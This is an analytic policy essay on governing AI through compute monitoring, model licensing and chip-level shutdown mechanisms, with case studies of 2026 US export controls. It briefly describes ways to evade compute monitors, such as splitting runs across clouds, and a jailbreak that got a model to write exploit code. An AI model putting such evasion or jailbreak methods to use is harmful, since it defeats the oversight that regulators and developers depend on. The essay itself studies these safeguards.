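A regulator can estimate the compute in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed it achieved, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. If 10,000 of them run at 30% of that speed, they reach 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's reporting threshold, in 39 days.

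Cloud companies already record chip types and hours of use for billing, and Ansari rates this as the most readily available form of monitoring. But billing records don't show exactly how much computing the chips did. 10,000 chips running at 60% of their top speed do twice as much computing as they would at 30%, for the same number of chip-hours. The records also leave out chips that developers run in their own data centres, and no single cloud company sees the whole of a run that is spread across several.

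A meter on the chip could count operations directly and sign the total with the chip's private key. H100s already have counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and users can reset them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, regulators depend on the figures that developers and cloud companies give them. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

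Even a total with no further detail is sensitive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if developers learn about each other's progress from leaked reports, or merely fear such leaks, they may rush and take less care over safety. Giving an agency fewer exact totals reduces what it can leak.

### Names and types of work

A compute total does not identify the customer, but cloud companies usually know who pays them, and "know your customer" rules would require them to verify this, as banks do. A list of everyone who rents AI chips would also be useful to tax inspectors or immigration officers. Ansari describes a proposal in which the cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning as the customer approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. The government would then have no reason to hold the names of customers below the threshold.

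Software can also guess what kind of work the chips are doing from their power use, memory traffic and communication with each other. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

A classifier that detects AI training runs can be highly accurate and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so 84% of its alerts will be wrong. If each alert automatically opened the customer's records to the oversight agency, the agency would mostly be looking at customers who had nothing to report.

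O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip maker could use such monitoring to keep its gaming and data-centre markets separate. Some customers have breached Nvidia's terms by linking large numbers of cheaper gaming chips together to train AI, and monitoring could stop this. The paper presents this commercial use as a reason for companies to adopt the technology, but it would also mean using a safety tool to protect prices.

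### Answering a question without showing the data

Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who don't want even the cloud company to see their data. The data stay encrypted outside a protected area of the processor. Before sending the decryption key, the customer receives a signed statement from the chip that shows which software is running in that area, and can withhold the key if it is the wrong software.

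A regulator could use the same technique. The regulator and a developer would agree on a program that checks, for example, whether a training dataset contains material about building weapons. The chip would run the program and sign the answer. The regulator would be unable to see the dataset itself (incapacity) and would need a new program for each new question (friction).

Confidential computing isn't ready for the largest training runs. According to Ansari's April 2026 review, it did not yet work across several AI chips at once, while leading models need thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly breached the protected areas in Intel's processors, for instance by using information leaked by the processor's behaviour.

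Software updates are another weakness, since an update could make a chip report more than its owner agreed to. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to the monitoring unless several countries had approved it. Nobody has built anything close to this, and Ansari found no prototype even for a related idea, in which several parties would have to approve a training run before it could start.

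### From counting to judging

A draft American rule shows how quickly monitoring can expand from compute to content. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The commerce secretary was to set a compute threshold for these reports.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule to carry this out. It called for the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. It also made reporting depend on whether a model could help with malicious activity, such as tricking people into giving up passwords or generating misinformation. The draft left the secretary to decide how to determine this.

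*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that this went further than earlier compute-based proposals. A cloud company can count chip-hours without opening a customer's files, but it may have to examine the model or its training data to judge what the model can do. The planned monitoring had thus expanded within three months, before anyone had collected any data. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

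Lu distinguishes between objective metrics, such as payment details and hours of computing, and access to content. The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect the metrics, because customers share them with the cloud company in the ordinary course of business. The government can probably also require companies to report them without violating the First Amendment. But if a law makes a company search encrypted customer data, courts may treat the company as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply. Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption software is compelled speech.

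This is a plausible reading of unsettled law. Lu acknowledges that the legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees that encryption creates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that courts have not settled when computer code counts as speech. Lu also doubts that the draft rule would have made cloud companies government agents, because it did not tell them to search and required them to report only what they knew, which would have given them a reason not to look.

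The distinction is useful to a designer, but if Lu is right, the Constitution offers the least protection for the records that are easiest to collect. Lu relies partly on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the phone numbers a person dialled. Phone records have since become much more revealing, and chip records could too. Limits on those records will have to come from statute or the design of the monitor.

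### Limits from before the monitoring existed

Researchers who wanted governments to monitor compute foresaw some of these problems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed five limits:

- Leave out small-scale AI computing and all non-AI chips. Data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.
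- Protect privacy, ideally by telling the regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules. That answer could be a single bit, a yes or a no.
- Use controls on compute only for harms so large that punishing someone afterwards would be inadequate.
- Review the thresholds and the list of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Put safeguards into law where possible, including limits on what regulators may ask for and whom they may ask.

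The annual review is the riskiest of these for mission creep. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold will eventually cover universities and small companies. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which will give a regulator good reason to lower the threshold. A yearly review makes raising and lowering it equally easy. A legislature could let the regulator raise the threshold without a vote but require one to lower it, although that would slow the response to a real danger.

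### Chatbot companies and the police

AI companies can monitor conversations without new chips or laws because their own computers process the messages. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) says the company monitors use to enforce its rules and that people who break them may lose access. American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they discover. Lu cites a report on stopping hackers linked to foreign states, which OpenAI had published by February 2024.

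Monitoring is now also used to predict violence. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will share less information that could be misused. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on harming others, and is working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, whether or not their chats show signs of violent intent.

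Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported users too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the company reported users to police twice within six weeks, without a published threshold for doing so. One of those users, in San Francisco, had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Anyone may report a threat against themselves, but in that case the company had a personal stake in a decision about a customer's private conversation.

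It is hard to say how much referrals have increased since 2025 because OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company also did not break down the total, so outsiders can't tell how many cases involved an urgent threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The report would be much more useful if it included the number of referrals each quarter, the reasons for them and how many turned out to be false alarms.

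There is a strong case for calling the police when someone seems about to kill another person. But a company's voluntary referral also lets police receive a conversation without first persuading a judge that they need it. Lu explains that the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply when a company searches for its own reasons. If police came to rely on these referrals, they could avoid the friction of getting a warrant.

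Human review before a referral would restore some friction, and a second reviewer could confirm that the case meets a written threshold. Human review may also matter in court, because American appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open material that only a company's software has flagged. Some threats are too urgent for an outside body to approve the referral first, but it could check a sample of cases afterwards, including ones the company decided not to report.

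### A monitor that reports one fact

Suppose a government wants to know about every training run above 10²⁵ operations, perhaps because such runs need a licence. A designer could give it a monitor that works like this:

1. The cloud company adds up the operations in each run and tells the monitoring agency only whether the total has passed 10²⁵.
2. The raw logs, which contain the exact total, the customer's name and the location of the chips, stay encrypted at the cloud company. The agency and a judge each hold part of the decryption key, and each approval covers one run.
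3. The cloud company deletes the logs 90 days after the run ends. It keeps the record of who opened them for several years, so that an intruder or a careless official can't count on the evidence disappearing.

The deletion period has to start when the run ends. A run on 10,000 chips takes 39 days to reach the threshold. If the monitor deleted all data older than 30 days, it would never count more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would never report the run. Alternatively, the monitor could keep a running total of operations and delete the detailed records sooner.

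The threshold also has to stay fixed. If the agency could choose a new one for each question, it could ask whether a run had passed 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then 4 × 10²⁵, and so on. Each well-chosen question halves the range of possible totals, so ten questions would reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. The agency would then know almost exactly how large the run was without asking the judge.

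Judges can be slow, and Britain's Biometrics Commissioner post was once vacant for almost a year. An application should therefore pause deletion of the logs for that run, so that the agency doesn't lose its evidence while it waits. The pause should end after a set time unless the judge extends it. Otherwise, the agency could keep any log indefinitely just by applying.

Requiring a judge to approve every training run is practical because few companies train models this large. That requirement would be much harder to keep for a monitor that covered millions of chatbot users. A basic version of the training monitor could start with billing records and move to on-chip meters once they exist. It would be weakest for developers that own their data centres, because they would be reporting on themselves.

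### What it would miss

A developer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the threshold. Ansari cites an analysis in which a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could be disguised as 58 runs of 10²². To catch this, cloud companies would have to compare customers, which would mean sharing the names that the design keeps apart. Training over ordinary internet connections makes splitting easier. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on computers spread across continents.

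The monitor would also miss dangerous capabilities that require little compute. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. Sastry, Heim and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Some specialised biology models are also small, which is why Biden's order set their threshold a thousand times lower than the one for other models. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

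A "yes" from the monitor doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. If someone used the model in an attack a year later, investigators would find that the cloud company had deleted the logs.

### The case for richer monitoring

These gaps are a serious argument for collecting more information. Lu, who favours narrow monitoring, concedes that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. Governments want to know what a model can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that. A regulator who could inspect training data might notice a small model learning to design pathogens, which no compute threshold would reveal.

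More detailed monitoring could also mean fewer restrictions on chip exports. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could reliably see where its chips were and what they were doing, it would have less reason to extend export controls to more countries. Customers in those countries might prefer a monitored chip to none. International agreements would also need strong evidence, because each country would want proof that the others were complying.

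The best way to meet these needs is usually to add another narrow question. A government worried about pathogens could require a check for certain biological data, with its own threshold and approval, and leave the rest of the training data unread. Confidential computing may eventually make such checks practical for large runs. But approved questions only cover dangers that someone has thought of, and an investigator who can read everything might recognise a new one. A designer who chooses the narrow monitor accepts the risk of missing a new danger in exchange for a tool that is much harder to repurpose.

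## Friction in the licensing of AI models

Licensing gives officials more power than monitoring does, because they can stop a developer from training or releasing a model. It also shifts friction from the official to the developer. FBI staff had to write the reason for each search themselves, which discouraged them from searching, whereas a licensing official only has to read a form that the developer has filled in.

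### Who pays for the paperwork

Suppose applying for a licence costs $2 million in tests, lawyers and staff time. That adds 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million training run and 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. If the agency doubles the length of the form and the cost doubles too, the small developer's added cost rises to 80%, while the agency has only a little more to read. The added cost doesn't make it harder for the agency to require licences from more developers or to refuse applications for new reasons.

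The paperwork can even make the licensing requirement harder to remove. A large company that has already paid for a compliance department has an advantage over rivals that can't afford one, so it has a reason to defend the requirement. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

To guard against mission creep, friction has to fall on the licensing agency. A legislature can set a deadline after which applications are approved automatically, require written reasons for each refusal, allow appeals to an independent reviewer, make the agency publish its decisions, and limit it to a fixed list of grounds for refusal.

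American film censorship is a useful precedent. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and a cinema that disagreed with the board had to go to court. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have licensed it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the procedure and ruled that a board wanting to ban a film must go to court itself, within a short fixed time, and prove its case. This friction limited the censors without abolishing them, and Maryland kept its board until 1981.

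It is unclear whether the same protection covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway.

### How a licence spreads

A licensing requirement can spread to smaller models if the threshold falls, or if it stays the same while computing gets cheaper. It can also gain new grounds for refusal. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, points to China, where a registration process turned into a licensing regime. The Chinese government can now veto AI products and control their output.

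An official can also use a licence to obtain concessions unrelated to safety. A company earns nothing from a new model until it can release it, so it has a strong reason to agree to whatever the official asks. The Institute worries that such concessions might serve the public at first and later restrict speech. The company may prefer not to disclose them, which makes this kind of creep harder to detect than a change in the threshold.

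### A threshold that widens by itself

A compute threshold is the number of computing operations above which legal duties begin. It is attractive mainly because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, takes about 9.4 million chip-hours on H100s running at 30% of their top speed. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the run costs about $23 million. The table is based on three assumptions: this cost halves every two years, 40 developers can afford such a run today, and their number doubles each time the cost halves.

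| Years from now | Cost of 10²⁵ operations | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Developers who can afford 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $23.4 million | $234 million | 40 |
| 2 | $11.7 million | $117 million | 80 |
| 4 | $5.8 million | $58 million | 160 |
| 10 | $730,000 | $7.3 million | 1,280 |

The number of developers needing a licence is only an illustration, but an increase is hard to avoid. A licensing requirement meant for a few large companies would gradually reach universities and start-ups without anyone deciding to extend it, much as Sweden's metadata rules came to permit more intrusive surveillance.

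Friction on change therefore has the opposite of its intended effect here, because a compute threshold that is hard to change will cover more developers every year. For a run at the threshold to keep costing $23 million, the threshold would have to double every two years and reach 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations after ten years.

However, algorithms also improve, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in ten years may be much more dangerous than one trained with 10²⁵ today, and some of the widening in coverage could be justified. A legislature could let the threshold rise on a schedule and allow the agency to pause the rise if it publishes evidence that models just below the new level are dangerous. The agency would then have to produce that evidence to keep smaller developers covered.

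### Who can move the threshold

Existing laws handle updates very differently. The EU and state laws in the table impose duties such as notification and safety reporting rather than licences, but a licensing law would also need a rule for updates.

| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by three more |
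| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The state legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology starting by January 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency could have reset the number of operations by regulation from 2027 |
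| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials |

The Commission can respond fastest to new technology. It can move the threshold in either direction and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users. But it must publish a list of the models it has designated, and a developer can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months.

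California makes its threshold of 10²⁶ operations harder to change, so more developers could cross it as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test offsets much of this, because cheaper chips alone won't bring a university $500 million in AI revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also starts from 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047's price test would have excluded models that were cheap to train, including any dangerous ones.

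The federal threshold is a more direct measure of what worries the government than a count of operations. But it is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has lowered it.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the White House began working on a response. Some officials compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press reports that a draft in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to selected partners. The final order cut this to 30 days.

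President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It required officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model first.

The order also says that nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had pushed for the disclaimer to prevent regulatory capture by the biggest laboratories.

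The disclaimer covered only the section on frontier models, and another section preserved every power that agencies already had under other laws. The order also created no rights that a company could enforce in court. On 8 June Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department used export controls four days later.

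### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

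Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of this kind of export control.

The government had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said another company claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or bypass its safeguards. The administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

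Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. The technique came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, and there was no independent reviewer to check the results, although they were specific enough to be checked.

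The legal basis was also weak. Commerce had sent an "is informed" notice, which lets it tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the notice cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its restrictions to foreigners from every country. The notice did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

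Export rules also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model millions of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. The Review finds this argument strained because, under Commerce's own rules, potential access to technology is not a release.

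On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also caused more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also offered the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, and there is no public evidence that officials demanded any of it, but a company negotiating for the return of its best model is in a poor position to refuse such demands.

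### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without receiving an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this as a government request and said such a process should not "become the long-term default". It complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. The administration cleared that release on 8 July.

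The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to other developers. The timing makes this plausible, though a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI was already working with the government on the release when Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may have expected some restrictions anyway, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

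Officials can get around almost all the friction a legislature might put on a licence by making a request instead of a decision. An official who asks a company to wait has not refused anything, so there is no decision to explain or appeal.

### The frictions that were missing

| Friction on the licensor | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closed list of grounds | Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence without naming a military-intelligence use |
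| Written reasons | The letter gave no specific details, and officials described the jailbreak verbally |
| Deadline | The controls lasted until Commerce chose to lift them |
| Appeal | The executive order gave companies no enforceable rights, and export law limits court review |
| Publication | The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later |

The lack of an appeal matters most, because Congress had removed the right to appeal in advance. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary administrative procedure, including the usual right to challenge an agency in court. Constitutional claims are still possible, and the company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

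These exemptions make sense for missile parts, where a public hearing could help an enemy. Some supporters of AI licensing want similar exemptions so that a regulator can keep pace with new models. The events of June 2026 are a reason to worry about what else such a regulator could do quickly.

A disclaimer covering all federal law might have prevented the order, but only Congress could have written one that limited the Commerce Department's statutory powers. Germany likewise kept its motorway toll data from the police only after parliament prohibited their use under any other law.

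### Rules that only large companies have read

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed it with selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

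The campaign group Protect Democracy Project sued for records on the AI testing framework. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 documents it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) says the framework is only seven pages long. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September.

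The tests should be kept secret because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those risks don't explain why the public can't know who makes a decision or how long it takes. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, lists some of the unknowns: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

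The secrecy has also produced something close to the capture that Sacks wanted to avoid. Large laboratories have seen the review's rules and can prepare their next models accordingly, while start-ups have to guess what the rules are.

### The case for licensing and against it

Advocates of licensing argue that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. If a model helps someone shut down a power grid, a fine won't undo the damage, and if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall every copy. Reviewing a model before release also causes less disruption than withdrawing it later. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 after users had begun to rely on it.

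The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supports a mandatory system, with the order's classified tests as a foundation. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law. That position deserves some suspicion because Anthropic could afford a licence more easily than most AI companies, but it had also just experienced the alternative.

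Critics answer that whoever controls releases gains too much power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but denies it to the Democrats. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

These examples are hypothetical, but the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the export controls were part of this feud. The quick restriction of GPT-5.6 suggests officials were also worried about hacking. Without written reasons, outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

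Critics on the right reached a similar view of the system. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval regime. The government controlled releases in June even though Congress had never created a licence, so refusing to create one doesn't prevent such control. Most of the usual protections were also absent, so the events of June don't show that licensing must lead to abuse. A narrow statutory licence would probably be safer than the present arrangement if it replaced the other ways the government controls releases.

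### A licence that restrains the licensor

Such a law could let the agency refuse a license only if a model gives serious help with attacks on critical infrastructure or with building weapons of mass destruction. The agency would have 30 days to decide, and a judge could grant one extension. In an emergency, officials could immediately block a release for 14 days, but they would have to give the company and the court their reasons in writing. The law would bar the government from using export controls to block releases, and officials would have to publish any informal request to delay a model.

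Under these rules, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June, four days before Commerce lifted it, unless a judge had renewed it. The GPT-5.6 restriction lasted twelve days, so the time limit would not have shortened it. The main gain in both cases would have been a record of the government's reasons and, for Anthropic, a judge who could test them.

If six developers apply each month and the agency can review only four models, automatic approval lets two models a month go out unreviewed, while automatic refusal makes the queue grow by 24 models a year. A government can therefore underfund the agency to undermine the licence under automatic approval, or to hold back AI companies under automatic refusal. The law could reduce both risks by requiring the agency to review the most capable models first and by making developers pay for reviews in proportion to their revenue. The fees should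 go into the general budget, with the agency's funding set separately, so that the agency doesn't earn more by licensing more models.

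## Friction in shutdown mechanisms for AI

A licence can keep a dangerous model off the market, but to stop one that is already running, a government needs a way to switch off or slow down the computers it runs on. This mechanism has to work quickly in an emergency, such as a model breaking into power stations, and be very hard to use against a commercial rival, a critic or a whole country. Much of the friction that would prevent such abuse would also delay the response to an emergency.

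### What exists and what is only a proposal

Cloud companies already cut off customers by suspending their accounts. Developers can also withdraw their own models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But these methods depend on a company's cooperation. They don't reach chips in a developer's own data centre, and a customer can move to a cloud company in another country. Several proposals would therefore build the shutdown mechanism into the chip.

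| Mechanism | How it stops or slows a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud cut-off | The cloud company suspends the customer's account | In wide use |
| Expiring chip licence | The chip slows down or stops when its licence runs out | Proposal; some components exist |
| Throttling | Circuits on the chip restrict its memory | Tested in simulation |
| Remote disabling | An authority withholds licences from particular chips | Proposal; needs research and political agreement |

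O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that work only if they have a cryptographic licence. In one version that Ansari reviews, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires, so a one-day job would take more than three months. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features under licence.

Ansari also describes a more drastic design by the researcher James Petrie. Thousands of small security blocks across the chip would each count down an allowance as the chip computes, and disable a piece of essential circuitry when the allowance runs out. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add only 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

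The length of a chip's licence determines how quickly a shutdown can take effect. If licences last 30 days, chips may run for up to another 30 days after the authority stops renewing them. One-day licences would stop them sooner, but the owner would need 365 renewals a year, and the authority could demand something in return for each one.

Remote disabling uses the same licences to shut down particular chips. If location checks show that someone has smuggled a chip into a country under export controls, the authority can refuse to renew the chip's licence. Ansari considers the main objection political, because whoever controls the licences has leverage over every country that uses the chips.

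Throttling is meant for cases in which nobody is sure that a model is dangerous. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, note that switching off a whole chip also stops any harmless work on it. They simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and found four ways to slow it by restricting its fast on-chip memory. Cutting one type of memory to an eighth of its size made the chip up to 80% slower at processing a prompt but hardly affected how fast it wrote the answer. Making the same memory respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing of the answer.

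The extra circuitry would be tiny, and performance would settle at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second at 1 GHz. But an 80% cut only makes a task take five times as long, and an owner could often make up for that by using five times as many chips. The paper leaves open who should be allowed to trigger the throttling.

### Nvidia's objection

In the summer of 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says they create single points of failure. He cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government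 access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia's processors are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a mistaken shutdown could endanger people.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese customers would hardly want chips that Washington could switch off. The security argument is still good, and Salt Typhoon's breach of police interception systems supports it. How much it matters depends on the design. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, anyone who steals the signing key can switch them off. If they stop when a licence runs out, a thief can use the key to keep them running, but has to disrupt the licensing authority to shut them down. Longer licences would give the authority more time to recover from such an attack.

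Nvidia objects most strongly to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. A publicly documented mechanism, limited to chips in large AI data centres, would avoid that problem and would not affect chips in CT scanners. It would not resolve Nvidia's other objection, that a kill switch is like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

### One set of signatures for every chip

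In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a mechanism that nobody could use selectively. It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if advanced AI began to threaten a catastrophe. He would choose this only if legal liability for AI developers and users proved too weak.

Industrial AI chips would contain a secure component that lets them run only if they receive a signature every week from each of three international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. They would sign a message that names no particular chip, such as "week 12 of 2030", so every chip in the world would accept the same signatures, and anyone could copy them. To shut down only one country's chips, the bodies would have to keep the signatures out of that country, but the signatures would be public and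 short enough for a traveller to carry in on a piece of paper.

The bodies might instead stop publishing the signatures and pass them privately to a favoured government. Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain (a public ledger), which would prevent this. A law ordering a shutdown would probably exempt the army and its contractors, whereas these chips would work the same way for every owner.

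Buterin also expects deliberate friction to discourage extending the scheme to consumer devices, because having to go online every week would be annoying. That may be optimistic, since phones already download updates without their owners noticing and could collect signatures the same way.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the bodies could stop one laboratory only by also stopping every hospital and weather service that used the same kind of chip, so they could realistically use the mechanism only in a global emergency. Even then, the chips would run for almost another week if the emergency began just after the weekly signing.

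The chips need signatures from all three bodies to keep running, so any one body can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If a cyberattack or court order prevents each body from signing in one week out of a thousand, there is also about a 14% chance of at least one accidental global shutdown in a year. The bodies could reduce this risk by signing several weeks in advance, but a deliberate shutdown would then take longer.

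According to Coinlive, one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed the plan would be very difficult, but said the same was true of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. The plan would also be temporary, because Buterin expects a laptop to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

### Five keyholders

Threshold signatures are a less extreme option than giving each body a veto. Suppose the five keyholders from the earlier example can order a shutdown, and each independently approves a justified shutdown with 90% probability and an unjustified one with 10% probability.

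| Approvals needed | Justified shutdown goes ahead | Unjustified shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Each figure adds up the chances of getting enough approvals. For an unjustified shutdown under the three-of-five rule, the calculation is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

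Three of five is a good compromise here, but even a 0.9% risk adds up if officials can keep asking. Over 100 independent unjustified requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%, compared with about 4.5% under the four-of-five rule.

The protection disappears if all five keyholders always make the same decision, because an unjustified shutdown then goes ahead 10% of the time, however many approvals the rule requires. If only three of them belong to a military alliance and vote as a bloc, the alliance decides alone under the three-of-five rule, so the risk is again 10%. The four-of-five rule also requires approval from at least one of the two outsiders, which reduces the risk to 1.9% and still lets 89.1% of justified shutdowns go ahead.

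A shutdown should require more approvals than any likely alliance could supply by itself. However, an alliance could then block the shutdown of its own dangerous AI.

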